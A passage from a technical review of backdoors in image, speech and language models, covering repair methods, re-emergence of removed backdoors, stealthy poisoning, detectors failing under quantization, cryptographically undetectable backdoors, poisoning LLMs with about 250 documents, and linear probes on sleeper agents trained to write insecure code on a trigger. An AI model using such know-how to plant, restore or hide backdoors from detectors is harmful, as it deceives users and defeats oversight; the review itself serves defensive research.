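| Sunglasses | 86.2% / 93.3% | 74.5% / 98.3% | 26.0% / 89.4% | 5.0% / 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1% / 78.4% | 31.9% / 92.3% | 9.2% / 92.3% | 2.4% / 86.5% |
| Mask | 99.7% / 69.2% | 21.1% / 73.1% | 48.2% / 75.9% | 3.3% / 63.5% |

The new repair removed the backdoor most reliably, but it left clean accuracy lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the same images did, by 27 points for sunglasses, 6 for the tattoo and 10 for masks. Amula and colleagues rank the methods with a score that gives equal weight to the relative fall in attack success and the share of accuracy kept. On that score, their method narrowly beats Zhu and colleagues' on sunglasses, 0.86 to 0.83. The better choice depends on how much the owner fears the backdoor, because a face-recognition system that is wrong more than a quarter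 of the time has limited use.

Amula and colleagues call this the first successful defence against semantic triggers. Liu and colleagues had already removed a sunglasses backdoor completely with Fine-Pruning in 2018, but their trigger was always the same pair of sunglasses, so the claim is more convincing for triggers that vary.

On CIFAR-10, the prototype-guided repair cut the success rates of six other attacks to below 7%, with clean accuracy between 83.6% and 90.7%. It was less effective on Tiny ImageNet with 1% of the whole training set poisoned, where attack success stayed between 14% and 21% and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. Most of the other repairs did worse there.

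Overall accuracy may also hide damage concentrated in one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that removing a backdoor can harm the target class more than the others, and criticizes most studies for reporting only an average. In a test set with ten equal classes, an average loss of two points could mean a loss of twenty points in a single class. A repair that pushes images away from the target class seems especially likely to harm that class more than the others, and Amula and colleagues' main results do not report accuracy for each class.

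### Whether the backdoor comes back

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger rarely works on the repaired model now, but the model may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. People often download a model and train it further, which may make the trigger work again.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly training repaired models on data that included a few poisoned samples. Attack success rose quickly in the repaired models but stayed low in clean control models trained the same way, so the few samples were not enough to plant a new backdoor. Models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning regained an attack success rate of about 82% on average, and those repaired with Feature Shift Tuning, a fine-tuning method from the same group, about 85%. Two other fine-tuning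 repairs and one that reconstructs the trigger also failed. The pattern held across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates.

This test requires someone to train the model on poisoned data again. An owner who uses the repaired model as is, or trains it only on trusted data, would not face that risk. But Min and colleagues also brought backdoors back by altering the inputs, without changing the repaired model's weights. This raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average, again with little effect on clean models.

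One repair did resist further training: Min and colleagues gave the defender the real trigger and fine-tuned the model on triggered images with their correct labels. Although a defender who has only the model cannot do this, one who has found the poisoned samples in the training data can, because it is essentially the relabelling repair that Chen and colleagues proposed with Activation Clustering. Finding the poisoned samples therefore allows a more lasting repair, as well as showing that there was an attack.

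To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined the models that lie between the backdoored and repaired ones. If $W_0$ holds the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the repaired one, a mixture of the two is

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For ordinary repairs, attack success climbed above 20% once t was below 0.5. For the repair that used correctly labelled triggered images, it stayed at about 2% or less until t was below 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the weights are still close to the backdoored model in the direction that affects the backdoor.

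Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, is meant for a defender who does not know the trigger. The defender reconstructs an approximate trigger and adds it to clean images, keeping their correct labels. Before each training step, the method temporarily shifts the weights a fixed distance towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the unshifted weights. This pushes the model further from the backdoor than a gradient computed at the unshifted weights would. A longer shift makes the repair more durable but lowers accuracy more, so the defender can choose the shift's length by watching clean accuracy.

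The table compares the two repairs with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. "After retraining" is the attack success after the repaired model has had the same brief training on poisoned data.

| Dataset | Repair | Attack success after repair | After retraining | Clean accuracy lost in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real trigger, correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.9 points |
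| CIFAR-100 | Real trigger, correct labels | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Path-Aware Minimization | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.3 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | Real trigger, correct labels | 0.0% | 0.9% | 2.4 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | Path-Aware Minimization | 1.6% | 7.5% | 4.9 points |

On average, Path-Aware Minimization works almost as well as the repair that uses the real trigger, although it reduces accuracy more. Some individual results are weaker. For example, with a trigger that differs from image to image, attack success on Tiny ImageNet rose back to 14.3%.

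*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) covered more attacks and was less favourable to Path-Aware Minimization. It confirmed that the method holds up against a simple patch, a warping trigger and a trigger that varies with the input, but the method did not reliably resist three other attacks, including one that adds a faint wave pattern to the image. The paper's own method, which builds on training the model to ignore artificial triggers, left average attack success at 12.5% after attempts to restore the backdoor. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and most of the other repairs in the comparison failed this test, as they had in 2024.

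Large models that answer questions about images show the same weakness. Yang and colleagues repaired a model with 7 billion parameters, then trained it on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After Fine-Pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, 50 samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. After their own repair, which removes the directions in the weights that poisoned training added, attack success rose much more slowly. They conclude that pruning suppresses the backdoor's behaviour but leaves its structure in the weights.

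Further training can also undo pruning more simply, by changing the weights that pruning set to zero. Xu and colleagues corrected their version of Fine-Pruning for this reason, and it now disables the pruned channels again after every training step. Someone who downloads a repaired model and trains it further would have to know which channels to keep disabled.

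## When poisoned inputs leave little trace

Every defence described so far relies on some trace of the backdoor: a separate group of training samples, an unusual direction in their representations, or channels that are idle or overactive. Tajalli and colleagues, whose study the first section cited for its 0.3% poisoning rate, measured how large such traces are. They applied ten attacks to four image datasets and recorded what each backdoor changed in the images, the representations and the weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places, but some successful attacks left very little of the trace that a particular defence relies on.

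### Three places to look

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues ran all ten attacks on ResNet18, usually poisoning 5% or 0.3% of the whole training set. This produced 76 backdoored models, one for each combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate they tested. They repeated most of the CIFAR-10 attacks on a second convolutional network, VGG16, and on ViT-Small, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another.

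They compared each image with its triggered version using ten measures of pixel distance and visual similarity. They used two main measures for the representations. The silhouette score, which Chen and colleagues also used, measures how well the poisoned and clean training samples form two groups. The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance measures how far the representations of triggered test images have shifted from the clean ones along directions that matter for classification.

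For the weights, they used two quantities that Zheng and colleagues introduced with channel Lipschitz pruning: the channel bound and the trigger-activated change. They report the largest channel bound in the network.

A defender could compute only the channel bound, because it depends on the weights alone. The other measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, so they are tools for researchers.

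The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned. "Image change" is the Euclidean distance between a test image without the trigger and the same image with it.

| Attack | Attack success | Image change | Silhouette | Shift in representations | Largest channel bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 6.09 |
| Simple patch (BadNets) | 100% | 2.84 | 0.355 | 2.54 | 7.99 |
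| Blended image | 94.8% | 4.92 | 0.276 | 2.08 | 5.76 |
| Patches, designed to reduce separation | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.050 | 1.91 | 9.91 |
| Blended image, designed to reduce separation | 87.9% | 4.97 | 0.149 | 2.10 | 7.70 |
| Clean-label | 98.9% | 9.98 | −0.007 | 1.90 | 6.88 |

### Evidence against latent separability

The silhouette scores are direct evidence that poisoned and clean samples need not form distinguishable groups. BadNets scored 0.355, but the patch attack designed to reduce separation scored 0.050 and still succeeded 92.2% of the time. The clean-label attack succeeded even more often with a score slightly below zero, which means its poisoned samples were on average no closer to each other than to the clean ones.

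The patch attack gave similar results when Tajalli and colleagues repeated the training 14 times. Across all 15 runs, which covered three target classes, the silhouette stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, and attack success was at least 80% in 13 of them. The lowest silhouette among 28 models with four other attacks was 0.37. However, those models were trained with 5% of the data poisoned, and a higher poisoning rate can raise the silhouette, which was 0.507 for BadNets at 5%. The poisoning rate may therefore account for some of the gap.

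Some detectors might still work when the silhouette is low. Tajalli and colleagues computed it after reducing the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. SPECTRE rescaled the data first and found poison that was invisible along the top principal direction. A two-dimensional map could hide that kind of difference too. The shift in representations also fell much less than the silhouette did, from 2.54 for BadNets to about 1.9 for the two quietest attacks. The triggered test images were still far from the clean ones, even though the poisoned training samples blended in.

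The channel bounds are even less useful to a defender. The largest bound was 6.09 in the clean model and 6.59 in a BadNets model at a 5% poisoning rate, a difference of 8%. Retraining a model under the same attack with a different random seed typically changed its largest bound by about 17%, so the difference could easily be noise. One clean-label attack, designed to leave little trace in the weights, produced a model with a largest bound of 3.60 at the 5% rate, well below the clean model's, and succeeded 92.9% of the time.

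Channel Lipschitz pruning compares channels within each layer, though, so it could still find a backdoor channel in a network whose largest Lipschitz bound looks ordinary.

### Why the measures disagree

Some disagreements arise because two measures of the same property can rank triggers differently. A patch changes a few pixels a lot, while a blended image changes every pixel a little. The BadNets patch is the smaller change by total distance (2.84 against 4.92), but the blended image is smaller by the largest change to any single pixel value (0.19 against 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1).

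The silhouette can mislead when the poisoned samples come from several classes. Suppose poisoned trucks gather on one side of the clean target class and poisoned birds on the other. The trucks are far from the birds, so the poisoned samples do not look like one tight group and the silhouette falls, even if both clumps are easy to see. Tajalli and colleagues found this kind of splitting with a trigger that warps the image. They therefore propose a second measure, which compares each source class with the clean target class separately:

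$$\text{overlap}=\frac{S(\text{clean})+S(\text{poisoned})}{M},$$

where $S$ is a group's average distance from its own mean and $M$ is the distance between the two means. They average the result over the source classes. If the clean samples have a spread of 2, the poisoned trucks a spread of 1, and their means are 6 apart, the overlap is 0.5. If the means are only 1 apart, it is 3.

On this measure, BadNets scored 0.63 at the 0.3% rate, the quiet patch attack 3.42 and the clean-label attack 5.92. The low silhouettes of the last two attacks are therefore due to overlap between their poisoned samples and the clean class on the map, not to splitting.

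The two measures of the weights differ because a channel can be powerful without responding to the trigger, or respond strongly without affecting the answer. Tajalli and colleagues combine them by multiplying the channel bound by the ratio of the trigger-activated change in the backdoored model to that in a clean one. This product can also understate a backdoor that uses very few channels, because it averages over all channels in the last convolutional layer. One such backdoor, created by modifying a finished model directly, had a channel bound of 17.8 and a trigger-activated change of 413, by far the largest on CIFAR-10, but its product was only 10.2, compared with 23.1 for BadNets.

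Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by each measure and computed the correlations between the rankings. Within each dataset, the average correlation was 0.69 between two image measures, 0.61 between two representation measures and 0.50 between two weight measures. Measures of different types agreed less, with averages of 0.42 between representation and weight measures, −0.09 between image and representation measures, and −0.28 between image and weight measures.

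The negative correlations suggest that attacks with less visible triggers leave larger traces in the weights, but the evidence is weak. Models with the same attack are not independent cases, and there were only ten attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this, the range of plausible values for the correlation between image and weight measures included zero. The broader finding, that measures of the same place agree more than measures of different places, still held after this adjustment.

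### Attacks that look stealthy because they failed

Poisoned inputs can leave little trace in a network's representations because the network never learned the backdoor. On Imagenette, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger succeeded 73.6% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and shifted the representations by 1.34. At a 0.3% rate, the shift was only 0.04, but the attack succeeded just 1% of the time, so the small shift is not evidence of good concealment.

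Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the 15 models whose attack success was below 60%, and again without the 25 below 80%. Both times, the same three attacks left the smallest traces, one in the images, another in the representations and a third in the weights. At the stricter cutoff, however, the top-ranked attacks for representations and weights each had only one model left, which is why the extra training runs matter.

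Among the successful attacks, those that left the smallest traces in the representations and weights generally had lower success rates, and those that succeeded nearly every time left larger traces. This trade-off was almost absent for changes to the images, where two attacks made very small changes and still succeeded close to 100% of the time.

Failed attacks also complicate the comparison between architectures. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their traces in the representations and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.73 between ResNet18 and VGG16 but only 0.35 between ResNet18 and the vision transformer. On the transformer, the warping attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 22.1%, and that of another nearly invisible attack fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. Their traces shrank accordingly. The weaker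 agreement may therefore reflect failed attacks as well as a real difference in how transformers represent images. The comparison doesn't cover traces in the transformer's weights, because the channel measures apply only to models with convolutional channels.

### Whether traces predict which defences work

If a trace is useful to a defender, defences that look for it should work better when the trace is larger. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three of the defences reconstruct the trigger, four (including Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE) look for poisoned samples or triggered inputs, and three (including channel Lipschitz pruning) repair the model.

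One study tested whether attacks that leave smaller traces are harder to stop. Because a weak attack can make any defence look good, the study controlled for the dataset and for the attack's success rate before any defence was applied. The link was strongest when trace size was measured in the part of the system that the defence targets. Trace size in the images mattered most for defences that examine inputs, in the representations for sample detectors, and in the weights for defences that repair the model. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

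Tajalli and colleagues warn against defining stealth by whether an attack escapes a defence. A defence can succeed only if the attack left a trace that the defence could use, but it may fail because the trace is somewhere else or because the defender chose a bad threshold.

### Detectors on compressed models

All of these measurements used models at full precision, but companies often compress a model before using it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether detectors still work afterwards. For $b$ bits, quantization replaces a weight $\theta$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

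$$Q(\theta)=s\cdot\text{round}(\theta/s),\qquad s=\frac{\max|\theta|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

If the largest weight is 0.7, the step for 4 bits is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, and 0.23 becomes 0.231.

Pandey and Ye trained one backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on German road signs. The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, and they poisoned 10% of each training set. They tested each model at full precision (32 bits), at 8 bits and with simulated 4-bit weights. They ran five defences on each version, for a total of ten tests per precision.

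| | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors detected | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Road signs, clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Road signs, attack success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each class, made all three detections. It found the backdoors in both models at full precision and in the road-sign model at 4 bits. The other four defences found nothing at any precision, so we can't tell from their results whether quantization affects detection.

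The way Pandey and Ye turned these defences into detectors may explain much of this. Several of the methods were not designed to give a verdict on a whole model, so each one needed a substitute rule:

| Defence | Rule for calling the model backdoored |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One class needs an unusually small trigger, more than 2 deviations from the median |
| Activation Clustering | In some class, k-means finds a sizeable smaller group and a silhouette above 0.15 |
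| Spectral Signatures | The top eigenvalue is large compared with the sum of the others |
| Fine-Pruning | More than 0.1% of neurons are dormant on clean inputs |
| STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same | More than 5% of inputs give unusually stable predictions, compared with the most stable 5% of clean ones |

According to the published procedure, every defence received only clean data. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned samples, and there were none. STRIP looks for triggered inputs, but its rule should count about 5% of clean inputs as unusually stable, which is right at the threshold. The Fine-Pruning rule checks for dormant neurons, which Liu and colleagues attributed to ordinary spare capacity as well as to backdoors. Pandey and Ye report no tests on clean models, so their study does not show how often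 any of the five rules would raise a false alarm.

The remaining defense, Neural Cleanse, found a trigger of size 215.6 for the target class on the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, compared with a median of 282.1 over all classes. On the 8-bit model, it returned 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where the search gets stuck. The identical values could also mean that the search never worked on the 8-bit model, for example because the software could not compute gradients through the compressed layers. In that case, a different search method might still find the trigger.

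The failure at 4 bits on CIFAR-10 matters less, since few people would use a model whose accuracy had dropped to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before compression. This is sensible, although their evidence comes from only one detector and one trigger. The advice does not help someone who receives only the compressed file. They also cite earlier work on backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model, so a defender should check the compressed version too.

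### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

These studies show particular detectors failing on particular attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues argue for a more general limit, using the example of cats in hats from the first section. An attacker may have added the hats, or they may have been in the original photos. The dataset and the trained model could be the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only those two things must produce the same result.

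An attacker can try to violate any assumption that a detector adds to get past this limit. The assumption that poisoned and clean samples are separable in latent space fails against attacks that reduce the separation. Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, but a trigger can be a large object such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned samples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, which can be false for clean-label poisoning. Still others assume that the features a model needs are common in the data, so that a few poisoned samples cannot outweigh them. These last defences can guarantee protection, but only against small numbers of poisoned samples if the model is to stay accurate.

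To make their own assumption precise, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or a red square. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance, on examples with the feature, of models whose training data contained $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of adding one more:

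$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

The paper gives two reasons for assuming that no natural feature is stronger than the trigger. First, the trigger must have a strong effect for the attack to succeed. If 750 poisoned images raise attack success from 0% to 90%, each adds 0.12 percentage points on average, so at some point one more image must add at least that much. Second, a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a detector would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

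To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they estimate how much each training image helps the model with every other image. Poisoned images help one another, because each teaches the model the same trigger. The method runs as follows:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For every image, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' performance on it from which other images were in the training data.
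3. Search for a group of images that help one another as much as possible.
4. Repeat the search 1,000 times from random starting points for each of several group sizes, and give each image a score for how often it appears in the result.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new model.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search in step 3 would find all the poisoned images and no others if the trigger is stronger than any other feature by a large enough margin and the linear formula is accurate enough. That search is too slow to run, so the method approximates it.

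The table shows accuracy on triggered test images after each defence, for four of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10. High accuracy means the trigger has little effect on the model.

| Attack and share of the whole set poisoned | No defence | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
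| Wrong labels, another attack, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

Khaddaj and colleagues' method was the most consistent, but it lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points in most tests. SPECTRE did far worse here than in its own paper, where it removed nearly all the poison from most attacks, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not explain the difference. An older method that also uses the model's behaviour instead of its representations gave higher accuracy than theirs on triggered images in six of the eight tests.

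The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the dataset was poisoned. Each model was trained on half the dataset, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more poisoned image changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training each model on 30% of the data solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining how the models treated the poisoned images, which a defender could not do without knowing which images were poisoned.

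The computation required is a larger obstacle. Each test required training 100,000 models, which is practical only for small networks and small datasets. The method also removes the same share of images whether or not there is an attack, so on clean data it would delete examples of the strongest natural feature.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A stronger limit on detection applies when the attacker controls training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, an attacker can plant backdoors in two simple kinds of network and no efficient test can detect them, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof for one kind of network assumes that lattice problems have no fast algorithm, and the proof for the other assumes the same of the planted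 clique problem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko still treated learning with errors, a closely related lattice problem, as hard.

Kaneko also proved that attackers who can only poison the data have less power. A backdoor can be treated as a rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, and the attacker plants it through training examples labelled according to that rule. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard to learn from examples would be safe from the defender, but the attacker could not plant it by poisoning either.

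Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides' models scored within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

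The proof covers only backdoors in which the attacker's secret enters through the labels, so it excludes attacks that optimise the poisoned images, as some clean-label attacks do. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered examples, which is usually the hardest thing to get. Finally, it concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

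### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such removal to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Their method uses only the suspect model's outputs and combines them so that an attacker's choices no longer affect the result.

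The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25 reliably, the user picks a random number, say 60, and runs the program on 17 + 60, which is 77, and on 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The user then runs it on 77 + 65, which is 42. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

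Like this program, a backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. To apply the same trick, the defender has to know how the correct answers to different inputs relate to each other, as they do in addition. Goldwasser and colleagues worked this out for three kinds of function.

The simplest case is a linear function of $n$ numbers. To get a reliable output for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the suspect model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^*$. If the points lie at distances 3 and 5 from $x^*$ in the same direction and the outputs are 11 and 15, the output at $x^*$ should be 5. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. The attacker can corrupt only a small part of that space, so both outputs are probably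 correct. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the answers at 3 and 5 could each be off by 0.1, the answer at $x^*$ could be off by 0.4. Errors grow more in high dimensions because the random points tend to be far from $x^*$. The guarantee limits this growth only to a factor of about $20n$, and an attacker can still control the answer within that margin. A refined version also uses some clean examples and assumes that the noise in them is not malicious. It reduces the factor to about $n^{0.9}$ and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

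For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender needs $d+1$ points on the line instead of two, and the suspect model must be accurate on all but a fraction of inputs smaller than $1/(20d)$.

The third kind of function takes $n$ inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of some of the inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

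$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues require the function to be Fourier-heavy, meaning that every nonzero Fourier coefficient has an absolute value of at least τ, which is 1/2 here. The defender queries the suspect model to find which terms have large coefficients, then discards the model and estimates those coefficients from clean examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its coefficients differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. In absolute value, its coefficients are therefore at least 1/3 for terms in the true function and at most 1/6 for all others. The attacker cannot change which terms the defender selects, so the new model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

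The table shows the cost of each method. The chance of failure falls as the safety parameter $s$ increases.

| Correct answers follow | New clean examples | Questions to the suspect model | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | None | Proportional to $s$, for each input | About $20n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | None | Proportional to $ds$, for each input | About $(nd^2)^d$ |
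| A Fourier-heavy function | Roughly $(s+\log(1/\tau))/\tau^2$, more if the error allowance is tight | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$, once | Small |

These repairs can take much less data or time than training a new model. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$, while the first method needs none. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, and the best known way to learn them from random examples takes far longer than this repair when $n$ is large.

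But the accuracy requirement can be very strict. For the majority vote of three inputs, the suspect model can be wrong on at most about 0.17% of inputs. For decision trees seven levels deep with 128 inputs, τ can be as small as 1/64, and the guarantee then holds only if the model makes at most about two errors in a million. The polynomial method has a similar problem. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the errors could grow by a factor of about 160,000, ignoring constants.

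The defender can measure the suspect model's accuracy with a few clean examples, and needs no access to its weights. But the defender has to trust that the correct answers follow a function of the right kind. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that methods that only query the model need some assumption of this kind. If the correct answers have no pattern, the answer for one input gives no information about the answer for any other, and querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new examples. Repairing the model would then take as much work as training a new one. For image classifiers, nobody has yet identified a pattern in the correct labels that would let a defender use these methods.

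## Backdoors in language models

Most of the models discussed so far pick one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model generates text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. For every token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 3,200 representations, and the defender must choose which to inspect. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt but has not started to answer.

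A backdoor in a language model may also have no target class. The attacker may want the model to output a fixed sentence, keep bringing up some topic, or help with requests it would normally refuse. Defences that examine the training data one class at a time can't be applied without labels, so spectral filtering of code models ranked the whole dataset at once. A defender who downloads a language model usually gets only the weights. The training text may run to hundreds of billions of tokens, and the supplier may not publish it.

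### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain keyword.

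The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but never reliably with 100. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. That percentage fits the largest model. For the smallest, it would be about 0.0035%, more than 20 times as large.

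They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means the text is clearly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 or more for the others. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time.

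This is a problem for defences that look for a group of unusual training samples. The proof for Spectral Signatures requires a wider gap between the clean and poisoned means as the poisoned share shrinks. At a share of 0.00016%, the means have to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. In practice the gap can be smaller than the proof requires, but it still has to grow as the share shrinks. Adding clean text therefore makes the poison harder to find without making the attack more difficult.

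The behaviour in these tests was very simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. The backdoor would also have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Clustering that finds the speaker's gender

Models that perform several tasks create another problem for sorting training data. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a speech model with three parts: an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector between them. The model transcribes a recording and predicts the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They planted a backdoor in one task at a time, with a typewriter click as the trigger. They poisoned 5% of the training recordings for transcription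 and 7.5% for the other tasks. With the default encoder, the attack success rate ranged from 93.7% to 99.2%.

They then applied Activation Clustering, which splits each class into two groups, to the encoder's outputs. Transcripts and ages don't come in classes, so they had to build substitutes for classes. For age, where the attacker's target was 25, they used everyone aged 18 to 32. For transcription, they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones.

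The method failed on all four tasks. In three of them, k-means mostly separated men from women. For the age backdoor, one group was 98% male and 35% poisoned. In the fourth task, the gender backdoor, the poisoned recordings were of men labelled as women, so a split by gender would have found them, but k-means did not make that split.

Chen and colleagues' test with merged digits suggests that Activation Clustering did poorly on the speech model because gender remains a strong feature inside every emotion class. Their network no longer had to tell sevens from eights, but the speech model has to tell men from women whichever emotion it assigns. The low poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation. If the six emotions are equally common, poisoning 7.5% of the whole set means that about a quarter of the "angry" class is poisoned, and Activation Clustering had worked well on images at similar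 shares.

K-means isolated the poisoned data in every task when it used four groups instead of two. But Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, and a defender would also have to work out which of the four groups to delete. Another group in the "angry" class looked just as distinctive, with the speaker saying "It's eleven o'clock" in 84% of its recordings.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether backdoors survive when one poisoned part is reused in a new system. When they froze a poisoned encoder and trained the connector and language model on clean data, the emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time, while the backdoors for transcription, gender and age failed. When they instead reused a poisoned connector or language model, the emotion backdoor worked 19.1% and 17.2% of the time, respectively, and the transcription backdoor worked 0% of the time. A clean dataset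 therefore does not guarantee a clean system if the encoder came from somewhere else, although most of these backdoors did not survive the transfer.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A defender without the training data can still inspect prompts as they arrive. In an early attempt in 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a very simple detector could identify when a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave. The sleeper agents were language models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to write insecure code or insult the user.

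Anthropic took generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the model's activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a linear probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it reached an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Anthropic left open whether the same probes would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

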